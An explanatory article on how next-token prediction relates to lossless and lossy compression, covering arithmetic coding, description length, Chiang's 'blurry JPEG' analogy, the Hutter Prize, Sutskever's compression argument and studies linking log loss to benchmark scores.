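# Compression and statistical approximation as accounts of what language models can and cannot do

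## Next-word prediction and the comparison with compression

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Predicting text well is mathematically the same task as compressing it well, so people with opposing views of these systems explain them by compression. Some conclude that a language model holds only a degraded copy of its training text. Others hold that no process could fit so much text into so few numbers without capturing a good deal of how the world works. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "compression" for several different claims.

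### What a language model computes

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a law article with a technical half, Lemley and Cooper (2026) give the simple example of a model that, after "The dog barked at the", may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon".

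Producing text takes a further step, called decoding. A decoding procedure uses the model's probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the procedure always picks the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same answer each time, apart from small effects of hardware and software. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and to "Truman" on the next, even though the model's parameters are identical on both runs.

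Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over a large body of text, now trillions of tokens, and repeatedly adjust its parameters so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. In post-training, they train it further on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards. This changes the parameters, so a chat model's probabilities are no longer just estimates of how a web page would continue. The mathematics of compression applies most directly to pretraining, although most people only use the finished chat system.

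The quantity that pretraining lowers is the log loss, also called cross-entropy. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, that token costs −log2 p bits. A probability of one half costs one bit, and each further halving adds another. The log loss is the average cost per token. Suppose a model meets the sentence "The kettle is on the stove", with each word as one token, and gives the words these invented probabilities:

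| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| kettle | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 |
| on | 1/8 | 3 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 |
| stove | 1/4 | 2 |

The sentence takes 22 bits to encode, so the log loss is 22/6, or about 3.7 bits per token. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would need 16 bits per token, or 96 in all. Nearly half of the trained model's bits are for "kettle", because many nouns can follow "The", and no amount of training would eliminate those bits entirely. Log loss also doesn't measure whether the sentence is true, so it would be the same if there were no kettle on the stove.

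### Three claims that share a word

Lossless compression, used by programs such as gzip, shortens data so that one can recover the original exactly. Lossy compression also shortens data, but one can recover only something close to the original. An MP3 file leaves out frequencies that people mostly cannot hear, and a JPEG image leaves out slight variations of colour that the eye barely registers.

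The encoding claim is that a language model can compress text without loss. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender can use arithmetic coding to transmit the kettle sentence in about 22 bits, and the receiver can recover it exactly. This works for any text, including text written after training ended, because a bad prediction makes the message longer but doesn't introduce errors. The claim is a mathematical result. But the 22 bits are useless to anyone without the model, and the result doesn't show what the model itself contains.

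The storage claim is about the parameters alone. It is the claim that they are a lossy store of the training text, from which one can roughly recover parts of that text. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who said in 2022 that training had compressed two billion pictures, totaling a hundred terabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That file, an image model, has room for only one or two bytes per picture, far too little to hold one. Most of what such a file contains must therefore be material that many pictures have in common, even if it stores a few in detail.

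"Lossy" also sounds more like damage than it need do. A compressor discards information relative to some purpose, and Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that a language model discards what does not help it predict. Their object is the network's internal representation of the text it is reading, which is a different thing from its store of training text. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and computed a ratio:

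optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

Here X is the preceding text, Z the internal representation and Y the text that follows. A ratio near 1 means that nearly everything the representation retains about the input also helps predict what comes next. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open-parameter model, the representations first gained information and then slowly lost what was irrelevant, approaching the bound as the log loss levelled off. Across six families of open models, a higher ratio was associated with better benchmark scores. This is only a correlation, and most of the estimates condition on single tokens because longer stretches of text recur too rarely to give useful counts. Still, the result is evidence against treating lost detail as a defect in itself.

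The most general claim is that learning from data means finding a short description of it. The description length of a body of data is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data with that model's help. A model that lists the data outright leaves nothing more to encode but is itself very long, while a trivial model takes almost no bits to state but leaves the data at full length. A good theory makes the total small. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) applies this measure to training by adding up the bits needed to encode every batch of text over the whole run, then adding the length of the training program.

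The full description length counts the model as well as the data, and a lower log loss shortens only the part that covers the data. A network large enough to hold its entire training text could bring that part close to zero while the full description stayed long. The philosopher Yetman (2025) therefore concludes too much in *Representation in large language models*, which states that a system that minimises log loss thereby achieves the minimum description length.

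### Chiang's essay

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang brought the storage claim to a wide audience with his essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", published in the New Yorker in February 2023, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The essay opens with the example of a photocopier.

Kriesel describes the real incident in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. In July 2013, he scanned a construction plan on a Xerox machine and got back the wrong floor areas in legible type. He noticed only because the copy listed one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85. The machine cut each page into small patches, grouped the patches that looked alike, stored one per group and reused it across the page. When it put a 6 in the same group as an 8, it printed a clean 8 in place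 of the 6. Kriesel explains that a lossless version of this method also stores the difference between each reused patch and the original, a step Xerox seems to have left out.

A lossless compressor and a lossy one can find patterns in the same way and differ only in whether they keep the corrections. In the kettle example, the corrections are the 22 bits. Under the encoding claim, these bits are kept and the text can be recovered exactly, whereas a chatbot answering from its parameters has no such bits.

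Chiang noted that the Xerox copies, unlike ordinary bad copies, looked fine. He described ChatGPT as "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web" whose approximations come out as grammatical prose. In a passage reproduced in the commentary *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web*, he wrote that the blurring "doesn't make the picture as a whole look less sharp". He explained hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that models produce, as the same kind of artefact. In his account, the system fills gaps in its stored material with likely wording, much as the copier filled a space with the nearest patch. Willison (2023), summarising the essay the day it appeared, called this "grammatically correct interpolation".

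Chiang then compared ChatGPT with students. A student who recites a textbook word for word may only have memorised it, while one who puts it in her own words seems to have understood it. Readers likewise credit ChatGPT with understanding its sources because it rewords them. Chiang argues that this rewording is a by-product of the information lost in compression, since a system that no longer has the exact words can only produce others.

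This argument shows that paraphrase does not prove understanding, but it does not establish that understanding is absent. Chiang himself observed that the best way to compress text full of arithmetic is to know arithmetic. For example, there are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and listing the answers at 8 bits each takes 80,000 bits. A short program for addition takes far fewer bits and works for numbers of any length. So enough compression can favour the rule over the examples. Models of the time made mistakes with longer numbers, which Chiang took as a sign that they had not found the rule, but later models have to be judged separately. Yetman concludes more generally that compression may be the process by which a model forms useful internal representations.

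Chiang was wrong to write that a search for an exact quotation in such a model would never find a match. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given only the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, generated a near-exact copy of the whole book. When they applied the same procedure to Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, the model generated fluent text that diverged from the book. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, had already amended the analogy to allow for this by saying that some parts of the JPEG are much less blurry than others.

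### Two early replies

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), posted on the blog Computational Complexity a week after the essay, objected that a JPEG is meant to reproduce one particular picture, while ChatGPT is not meant to reproduce a particular text. The post treats everything people have written as one random example of what they might have written. It compares training to making orange juice concentrate, with randomness removed like water, and generating text to adding fresh water back.

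The post gives this a mathematical form. Let x be an existing encyclopaedia article, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x exactly. Now look for a short program p that describes a set of m possible articles on the same topic, with x as a typical member, such that

|p| + log2 m ≈ K(x)

The program p describes what the members of the set have in common, and the log2 m bits single out x from the rest. Recovering x exactly requires both, but someone who only wants a good article on the topic can keep p and draw a member of the set at random.

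This argument corrects the standard of success. If the aim is a good article, different wording is no loss, and Chiang's blur comes partly from comparing the output with the wrong thing. Errors remain, however. When a chatbot states a falsehood, its version of the set includes articles that read well but are untrue, and the post concedes that no algorithm can find the ideal p in general. A reader commented that Chiang's "original picture" was the knowledge in the text, never its exact bytes. On that reading, a false statement is still a loss, and the two analogies are closer than the post suggests.

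Other critics thought the JPEG analogy was misleading from the start and preferred to call the model a simulator. In their picture, a prompt sets up a situation and a speaker, the model continues the scene word by word, and post-training settles it on one character, the helpful assistant. This corrects a different fault in the JPEG analogy, which describes the stored data but leaves out the computation. A language model computes fresh probabilities for each prompt, even if nobody has written that prompt before. The critics also warned against describing a system only by its training objective, since one could as well say that people "just" move their muscles in ways that tend to leave offspring. But the simulator analogy provides no measure of how faithful the simulation is, so it fits both crude and detailed simulations.

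### Approximation and capacity

These analogies all leave the same question open, and two definitions help to state it. A capacity is an ability, such as adding or tracking what other people believe, that explains success across a whole class of cases, including unfamiliar ones. A statistical approximation is a fitted function whose outputs match those of a capacity on the cases used to fit it, whatever produces the match. The list of 10,000 sums is an approximation of addition that is correct for every sum it contains but has no entry for 100 + 1.

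Some researchers who test models don't draw this line. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as measurable behaviour that stays significantly above a baseline and persists when the question and the prompt change slightly. By that definition the list has the capability, as long as the questions stay below 100. Linguists have an older distinction between competence and performance. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) describes linguistic competence as the ability to use one's knowledge of a language, and performance as the use itself, considered apart from that knowledge. Capacity, as defined here, is closer to competence.

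But observers see only performance. Yetman imagines a woman, Maha, who collects her children from school by an unfamiliar route and brings them home. She may have had a map, but she may also have tried every street, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Coming home without them would not show that she lacked a map either, since roadworks might have blocked the way. Yetman also gives the example of BERT, an early language model, which learned to judge that one sentence follows from another whenever the second uses only words from the first. This rule does well on common tests, but it would also make "the cat chased the dog" follow from "the dog chased the cat".

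How widely a method must work before it counts as a capacity depends partly on what we want to explain. Yetman points out that nobody would test a man's ability to make friends on jellyfish. Similarly, a shop that adds only small numbers loses nothing by using a list of sums, though the list fails when someone brings a number too large for it. Compression is relevant because it favors a rule whenever the rule is shorter than the cases it covers. Addition has such a rule, but the names of the world's capital cities don't, so a model that gets them right must have stored most of them individually. Even where a rule exists, training may not find it, and we can't tell from the log loss whether it has. For each ability, we therefore have to ask when fitting the data well amounts to having the ability, and whether it matters if it doesn't.

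## How a predictor of text works as a lossless compressor

The kettle sentence took 22 bits because the model gave its six words probabilities that multiply to 1/2^22. To turn the sentence into a string of bits, the sender needs a procedure that the receiver can reverse, usually arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s.

### Encoding and decoding four letters

*Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the message "AIXI" and an alphabet of three letters, A, I and X. The encoder starts with the interval [0, 1), the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. It divides this among the possible first letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. A has probability 0.45 and gets [0, 0.45), I has 0.3 and gets [0.45, 0.75), and X has 0.25 and gets [0.75, 1). The first letter is A, so the encoder keeps [0, 0.45).

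The encoder runs the model again with A as the preceding text. The probabilities are now 0.2 for A, 0.6 for I and 0.2 for X. (The paper's appendix lists 0.3 for I at this step, but its calculation uses 0.6.) The encoder divides [0, 0.45) in these proportions into [0, 0.09), [0.09, 0.36) and [0.36, 0.45), and keeps the middle piece because the second letter is I. The width of that piece, 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, is the probability of "AI". The ideal code length so far is −log2 0.27, or about 1.9 bits.

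After the X and the final I, the interval has shrunk to [0.322, 0.341). Any number inside it identifies the whole message, so the encoder looks for one that takes few binary digits to write. It halves [0, 1) repeatedly, writing 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper, until the remaining piece lies entirely inside the target:

| Bits written | Interval they pick out |
|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0.5) |
| 01 | [0.25, 0.5) |
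| 010 | [0.25, 0.375) |
| 0101 | [0.3125, 0.375) |
| 01010 | [0.3125, 0.34375) |
| 010101 | [0.328125, 0.34375) |
| 0101010 | [0.328125, 0.3359375) |

Only the last piece fits, so the message is 0101010. That is 7 bits, against 32 for four letters of ordinary text.

The receiver reads 0101010 as a binary fraction, 0.328125 in decimal, and runs the same model from the start. The first division is the same as the sender's, and 0.328125 falls below 0.45, so the first letter is A. Given A, the model produces the second division. The number lies between 0.09 and 0.36, so the second letter is I. Two more rounds recover X and I. The receiver also has to know when to stop, so the sender can state the length or include an end marker in the alphabet.

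Decoding works only if the decoder computes exactly the same probabilities as the encoder. Often it doesn't, because computers round their results and different chips add numbers in a different order. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, used Llama 3.1 to compress 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one MacBook Pro, then tried to decode them on another with a different chip. With standard arithmetic coding, none of the files decoded correctly. One wrong token changes the text that every later prediction is based on, so the errors spread.

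One remedy is to round the probabilities to a coarse set of values and send a few extra bits whenever the compressing and decompressing machines might round differently. At the coarsest setting, every file decoded correctly, but the compressed size of a Wikipedia sample rose from 7.8% of the original to 24.9%. This was still better than gzip's 46%.

### Why the code length is the log loss

At each step, the encoder multiplies the width of its interval by the probability of the token that came next. For a text x of n tokens, the final width is therefore the probability of the whole text under the model:

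P(x) = p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × … × p(xn | x1 … xn−1)

A string of k bits picks out an interval of width 2^−k. This can't fit inside the final interval unless 2^−k is at most P(x), so the code needs at least −log2 P(x) bits. If the binary pieces are no more than half as wide as the final interval, one of them must lie entirely inside it, wherever the interval happens to fall. Rounding −log2 P(x) up to a whole number and adding one bit makes the pieces that narrow. Hence

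−log2 P(x) ≤ code length < −log2 P(x) + 2

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so −log2 P(x) is the sum of the tokens' ideal code lengths, or n times the log loss on that text. For "AIXI" the ideal length is about 5.7 bits and the actual length is 7. The kettle sentence needs 22 or 23 bits. The overhead is less than two bits per message, which is negligible for a long document.

The same bounds hold on average. If texts come from a source D and the model is M, the expected code length lies between the cross-entropy H(D, M) and H(D, M) + 2, where

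H(D, M) = H(D) + KL(D‖M)

H(D) is the entropy of the source, the part of the expected code length due to real unpredictability in the text. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average. KL(D‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Training can reduce only the second term. Lowering the log loss on a body of text also shortens the file that an arithmetic coder would make from it using the model.

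### The 2023 experiment

Delétang and colleagues tested this on a gigabyte each of text, images and audio. The text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia download from 2006. The images were small greyscale patches from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the audio was speech from audiobooks. They compared language models, including Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, with two general compressors, gzip and LZMA2, and two specialised ones, PNG for images and FLAC for audio. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

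| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model's size counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

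These figures come from the paper's results table. Its abstract lists 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech for Chinchilla, but the model beats PNG and FLAC on either set of numbers. The comparison favours the older programs because they could use the whole file, while the language models worked on separate 2,048-byte chunks. On chunks of that size, gzip compresses the text to only 48.1% of its original size.

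Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its result on text should be treated with caution. Its results on images and speech are more surprising. Delétang and colleagues attribute them to in-context learning, in which the model's predictions adapt to patterns in the preceding bytes while its parameters stay fixed. The small network, which they trained only on Wikipedia, could not adapt in this way. It gave so little probability to the bytes that came next that it more than doubled the size of the images.

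Newer models give similar figures for text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*, measured 10.05% on enwik9 with a Llama model of only about a billion parameters. How well the model fits the text matters as much as its size. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, roughly halved the compressed size of model-generated text by first adapting the compressing model to similar text.

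### Two ways of charging for the model

The last column of the table is so different because a receiver without Chinchilla can't decode anything. Sending its 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, or 140 times the size of the text. Sending the parameters first and then the data, encoded with their help, is called a two-part code. Its length is

L(θ) − log2 Pθ(x)

where θ stands for the parameters and L(θ) for the bits needed to send them. The first term is a fixed charge, so it matters less as the data grows. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would have to compress nearly a terabyte of similar text before it overtook LZMA2.

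Smaller models reach that point much sooner. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 0.8 to 40.3 megabytes and tested them on a gigabyte of data from sources outside the training set. The networks compressed better than gzip, LZMA2, PNG and FLAC, even with their own size counted. But they did so only on kinds of data they had been trained on, so the ability of a text model to compress images did not carry over to networks this small.

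Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters at all. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first block of data with the untrained network, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their networks on that block, which leaves them with identical parameters, and use the result for the next block. By the end the receiver has all the data and the trained network too. The bits sent are the sum of the losses along the way:

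−log2 p1(x1) − log2 p2(x2) − … − log2 pn(xn)

where pi is the model trained on everything before item i. The description length in *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* is of this kind.

The two methods can give very different code lengths. Suppose the loss of a network with 10 million parameters starts at 16 bits per token, levels off at 4, and averages 6 over the first million tokens. The prequential code takes 6 million bits. The finished network could have encoded the same text in 4 million, so the other 2 million come from encoding text while the network was still learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this excess, the area between the loss curve and its final level, to estimate the description length of the trained model. The two-part code, at 16 bits per parameter, takes 160 million bits for the network and 4 million for the text, whereas sending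 the tokens without a model would take only 16 million.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, found gaps of this kind in real networks. In their test on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, the receiver already has the images and the sender transmits only their categories. This takes 166,000 bits if every category is treated as equally likely. A two-part code that lists each parameter at 32 bits took more than 428 million bits, over 2,500 times as many. Prequential coding took about 45,000 bits, or 27% of the 166,000. The networks used in these two codes each classified about 93% of new images correctly.

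These results are consistent because each length is only an upper limit on the shortest description. The prequential result proves that a short description exists, even though the full list of parameters used in the two-part result isn't one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the basic two-part method doesn't specify how to encode the model, and that the same model can be short in one code and very long in another. A large network can therefore compress its training data in the sense that matters for description length, but anyone sending the finished model to someone without that data still has to transmit the parameters.

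Blier and Ollivier note that networks can learn randomly assigned labels perfectly, although random labels can't be compressed. In prequential coding, the network must predict each label before it trains on it, so memorising the label afterwards doesn't shorten the code unless the same example recurs. However, the receiver has to repeat the whole training run to decode the data. Some compressors still work this way. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, which learns from the file as it compresses it, led a long-running public ranking of text compressors.

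### The shortest program and the ideal predictor

Both codes approximate a theoretical limit, the shortest-program length K(x) from the orange juice analogy, whose usual name is Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, whatever the text, but no general procedure can compute it. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from 1964, applies the same preference for short programs to guessing what comes next. His predictor is a weighted mixture of all the predictors that one can write as programs, and a predictor q whose program is ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^−ℓ(q). The mixture gives a text x the probability

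S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x)

The sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so

−log2 S(x) ≤ −log2 q(x) + ℓ(q)

The right-hand side is the length of a two-part code that first sends q and then uses q to send the text. Solomonoff's mixture therefore does at least as well as the best such code. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a text well, the mixture needs at most 1,000 more bits than that program to encode the text, however long the text is. No computer can run the full mixture, so it serves only as a standard for real predictors.

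### From compressor back to predictor

The conversion also runs the other way, because a compressor implies probabilities. If ℓ(x) is the compressed length of the text so far and ℓ(xb) is its length with one more character b, then b gets a weight of

2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb))

A compressor can be used to predict text by treating a character as more likely the fewer bits it adds to the compressed output. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to generate text. They gave it 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords and sampled the next 100. Gzip produced gibberish such as "thformp0iufoof", while Chinchilla continued with fluent sentences about peerages.

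The conversion is partly at fault. gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a reference to its earlier appearance, so testing one character at a time can miss a saving that appears only once the whole string is in place. Code lengths also come in whole bits, so the ratio between two weights is always a power of 2. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives the example of a source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The closest weights that whole-bit code lengths allow are 2/3 and 1/3, which waste about 14 bits per 1,000 symbols. This waste grows with the length of the text, whereas arithmetic coding adds its overhead only once.

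Mazor and colleagues avoid this loss by working with complete texts. They prove that next-token prediction is equivalent to compression under three conditions. The calculations must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no code word is the beginning of another. The compressor must be monotone, meaning that if one text comes before another in dictionary order, its code does too. An efficient predictor whose expected loss is within δ bits of the minimum then yields a compressor within δ + 2 bits of the minimum, and an efficient monotone compressor within δ bits yields a predictor within δ bits. These figures are for whole texts, not single tokens.

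Feeding random bits to the decompressor turns it into a predictor. A text with a code of k bits comes out with probability at least 2^−k, because that is the chance that the random bits begin with its code. The probability of a particular opening is the share of all random strings that decode to texts with that opening. In a monotone code these strings lie next to one another, so a binary search can find the two ends of the block and measure it. In other codes they may be scattered, and there are far too many strings to check one by one.

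The order condition is necessary if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes they exist, though nobody has proved it. If they do, one can construct texts in which a long scrambled passage comes first and the short key that generated it comes last. A compressor needs to store only the key, which is as short as any code for the text can be. An efficient predictor working from left to right has to predict the scrambled passage before it reaches the key, so it can do little better than guess, and its excess loss grows in proportion to the length of the text.

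Mazor and colleagues use this to explain the poor results of turning compressors into generators. For gzip, though, weak compression is a simpler and sufficient explanation. On 2,048-byte chunks of Wikipedia text, it uses about 3.8 bits per character, compared with about 0.7 for Chinchilla. Even a perfect conversion would preserve that high loss and produce a weak predictor.

### What the equivalence proves

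The equivalence between prediction and compression concerns only the length of a message between two parties who share a model, not what the model contains. A receiver can recover every pixel of a photograph compressed with Chinchilla, even though the model's parameters almost certainly don't contain the photograph, because the compressed file supplies whatever the predictions missed.

Code length also depends only on the probabilities the network assigns, not on how it computes them. If one model stores the list of 10,000 sums and another does the addition, but both assign the same probabilities, they compress a page of those sums to the same number of bits.

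## What a low average prediction error says about ability

Log loss could be a good guide to which of two models is more able overall, even though it doesn't show how a model arrives at its probabilities. Some researchers go further and hold that better compression is greater intelligence.

### The Hutter Prize and the perfect compressor

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has offered prize money for compression since 2006. Entrants must now compress enwik9, the same gigabyte of Wikipedia text that Delétang and colleagues used, without loss (*500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*). Beating the record by 1% earns 1% of a nominal 500,000 euros. An entry's size includes its decompression program, which must run in under 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours. In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set a record of 110.8 megabytes, or 11.1% of the original. Chinchilla compressed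 the text to 8.3%, which would beat that record if the model's 140 gigabytes of parameters didn't count. The contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, states that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures".

The case for this is clearest for a perfect compressor. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* claims that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that a judge takes it for a person. A perfect compressor of human text would have the true probability of every conversation. For a question q and an answer a, it could compute

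P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

and then reply as people do, with the same mixture of answers. However, this tells us little about a compressor that merely comes close. The 2024 record works out at 0.89 bits per character, already below the 1 bit or so that Claude Shannon estimated for English in 1950, although the file's repetitive markup makes the two figures hard to compare. Nobody claims that the winning program could pass for a person.

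An essay also titled *Hutter Prize* accepts the theory behind the contest but objects to its rules, because a fixed gigabyte of text and tight computing limits rule out the large models and long training runs that produced most of the recent progress.

### Sutskever's argument about two files

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to learning in "An Observation on Generalization", a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute. He started by noting that pretraining lacks a guarantee that supervised learning has. In supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct answer, and a theorem guarantees that a model with low error on many more examples than it has parameters will also have low error on new examples from the same source. In pretraining, developers lower the loss on unlabelled text and hope that the model will then be good at something else.

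A transcript of the talk, *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, records his answer. Let U be a large unlabelled file and T the data for the task that matters. A good compressor that receives both files together should use patterns in U to save bits on T. If C stands for compressed length, then

C(UT) ≤ C(U) + C(T)

The difference between the two sides is the structure shared by U and T that the compressor found. For example, if U and T are different lists of sums, compressing them together requires storing an addition program only once, instead of once for each list.

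Sutskever then defined regret as the bits on T that a better use of U would have saved. A method with low regret has extracted nearly all the help that U can give, even if U turns out to be useless. The ideal is K(T | U), the length of the shortest program that outputs T when it can consult U. No rival compressor can do much better than this program, which could always contain the rival's code and run it. No general procedure can find the program, and in 2023 there was also no good way for a network to consult a huge dataset while making a prediction. But ordinary joint compression does nearly as well, because up to a small logarithmic term

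K(UT) = K(U) + K(T | U)

Sutskever finally extended the argument from this ideal to real networks. A neural network is a small computer, and training searches among the programs it can run. Lowering the log loss on U and T together compresses them jointly, ignoring the bits needed to describe the parameters. He concluded that larger networks should come closer to the ideal compressor and have lower regret.

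As evidence, Sutskever described iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that learned to predict the next pixel of an image. He chose images because, as he conceded, one can explain what text models do without mentioning compression. The OpenAI team fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal representations and found that the better the model predicted pixels, the better the classifier recognised objects. On ImageNet, the classifier nearly matched the best unsupervised methods of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* gives the same account of the experiment.

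He also admitted that the theory still needed "lots of waving of hands", and it needs the most in the step to real networks. Suppose the training text has ten trillion tokens and the network's loss is 0.01 bits per token above the ideal, for a total excess of 100 billion bits. A task file of a million tokens takes only about 16 million bits uncompressed. The network could therefore make no use of U for this task and still be that close to the ideal overall.

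A related theorem from 2025 has a similar gap. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, report it in their survey of the theory of language models. For n tasks with m examples each, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2mn)

where L is the number of bits needed to encode the models for all the tasks jointly. Tasks that share structure make L smaller, which tightens the guarantee, much as Sutskever's argument would suggest. But both errors are averages over the n tasks, so a model can satisfy the theorem and still do badly on one of them.

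By November 2025 Sutskever was less satisfied with real models, saying in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* adds that he was puzzled that they did so well on benchmarks but so badly in practical use. Both remarks are consistent with his theorem about ideal compressors, but they suggest that trained networks are further from that ideal than their test scores imply.

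### Loss and benchmark scores

The thesis also implies that models with lower loss should score higher on tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, using 31 public models and 12 benchmarks that covered knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. For each of these three domains, they collected roughly 100 million characters of matching text from web pages, GitHub code or mathematics papers, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They measured loss in bits per character because different models divide text into different tokens.

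The correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95 in each domain, where −1 would mean that the models lay exactly on a falling straight line. Across all three domains together, it was −0.93, and scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points. The overall figure can include at most 19 models, because the specialised coding and mathematics models were tested only in their own field.

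The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the test, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with the loss on code. They also excluded three Qwen models from the mathematics fit. These models scored higher than expected from their loss and had probably seen questions from two of the benchmarks in pretraining. Training on benchmark questions can therefore raise a score without a matching improvement in compression.

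Conklin and colleagues looked at the models' internal representations instead. Their standard is the information bottleneck, a rule for deciding what a lossy compressor should keep. It minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where X is again the preceding text, Z the representation and Y the text that follows, and β sets how much a bit of information about Y is worth. The optimality ratio, I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z), measures how close a model comes to the limit that this rule sets.

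To estimate these quantities, they ran each model on 10,000 samples of web text and recorded the list of numbers that each layer produced for each token. They treated each list as a direction in space and measured how evenly the directions were spread. If the directions for one input token are much less spread out than the directions for all tokens, the representation holds a lot of information about the input. Grouping the directions by output token instead measures how much information the representation holds about the text that follows.

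Across 47 open models and six benchmarks, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average score, so closeness to the limit accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranking. The correlation was only 0.08 for information about the following text alone, and −0.38 for information about the input. The ratio predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions. How much the representations reveal about which of two answers people preferred had a higher correlation, 0.76, so the kind of information a model keeps matters as well as how efficiently it keeps it.

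### What the correlations leave open

These results suggest that anyone can estimate the average score of a new base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, to within a few points by measuring its log loss on suitable text. But they don't show that lower loss produces the ability. Larger models with more and better training data tend to improve on both, which could explain why the two are correlated.

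A correlation also only compares models with each other. If all 31 models lacked some ability and each scored five points lower because of it, the correlation would not change.

No one knows how much of a model's remaining loss reflects patterns it has failed to learn. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites losses of 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3 on a varied collection of text. Part of that loss comes from the real unpredictability of the text, but the loss alone doesn't show how much. This unpredictability sets a limit, and a loss below it on training data is a bad sign, because a model can reach it only by memorising accidental details of that text. In experiments with small networks, Badger and Neligeorge got better results on new text by training towards their estimate of the limit without going past it.

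Even a model's exact distance from the limit wouldn't show which abilities it lacked. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on tracking what a character believes. In a story, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, her brother pockets them while she is out, and the next word is where she looks first. A model that tracks her belief gives "drawer" a probability near 1. A model that guesses evenly between "drawer" and "pocket" pays one extra bit. The effect on the log loss is

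1/10,000 × 1 bit = 0.0001 bits per token

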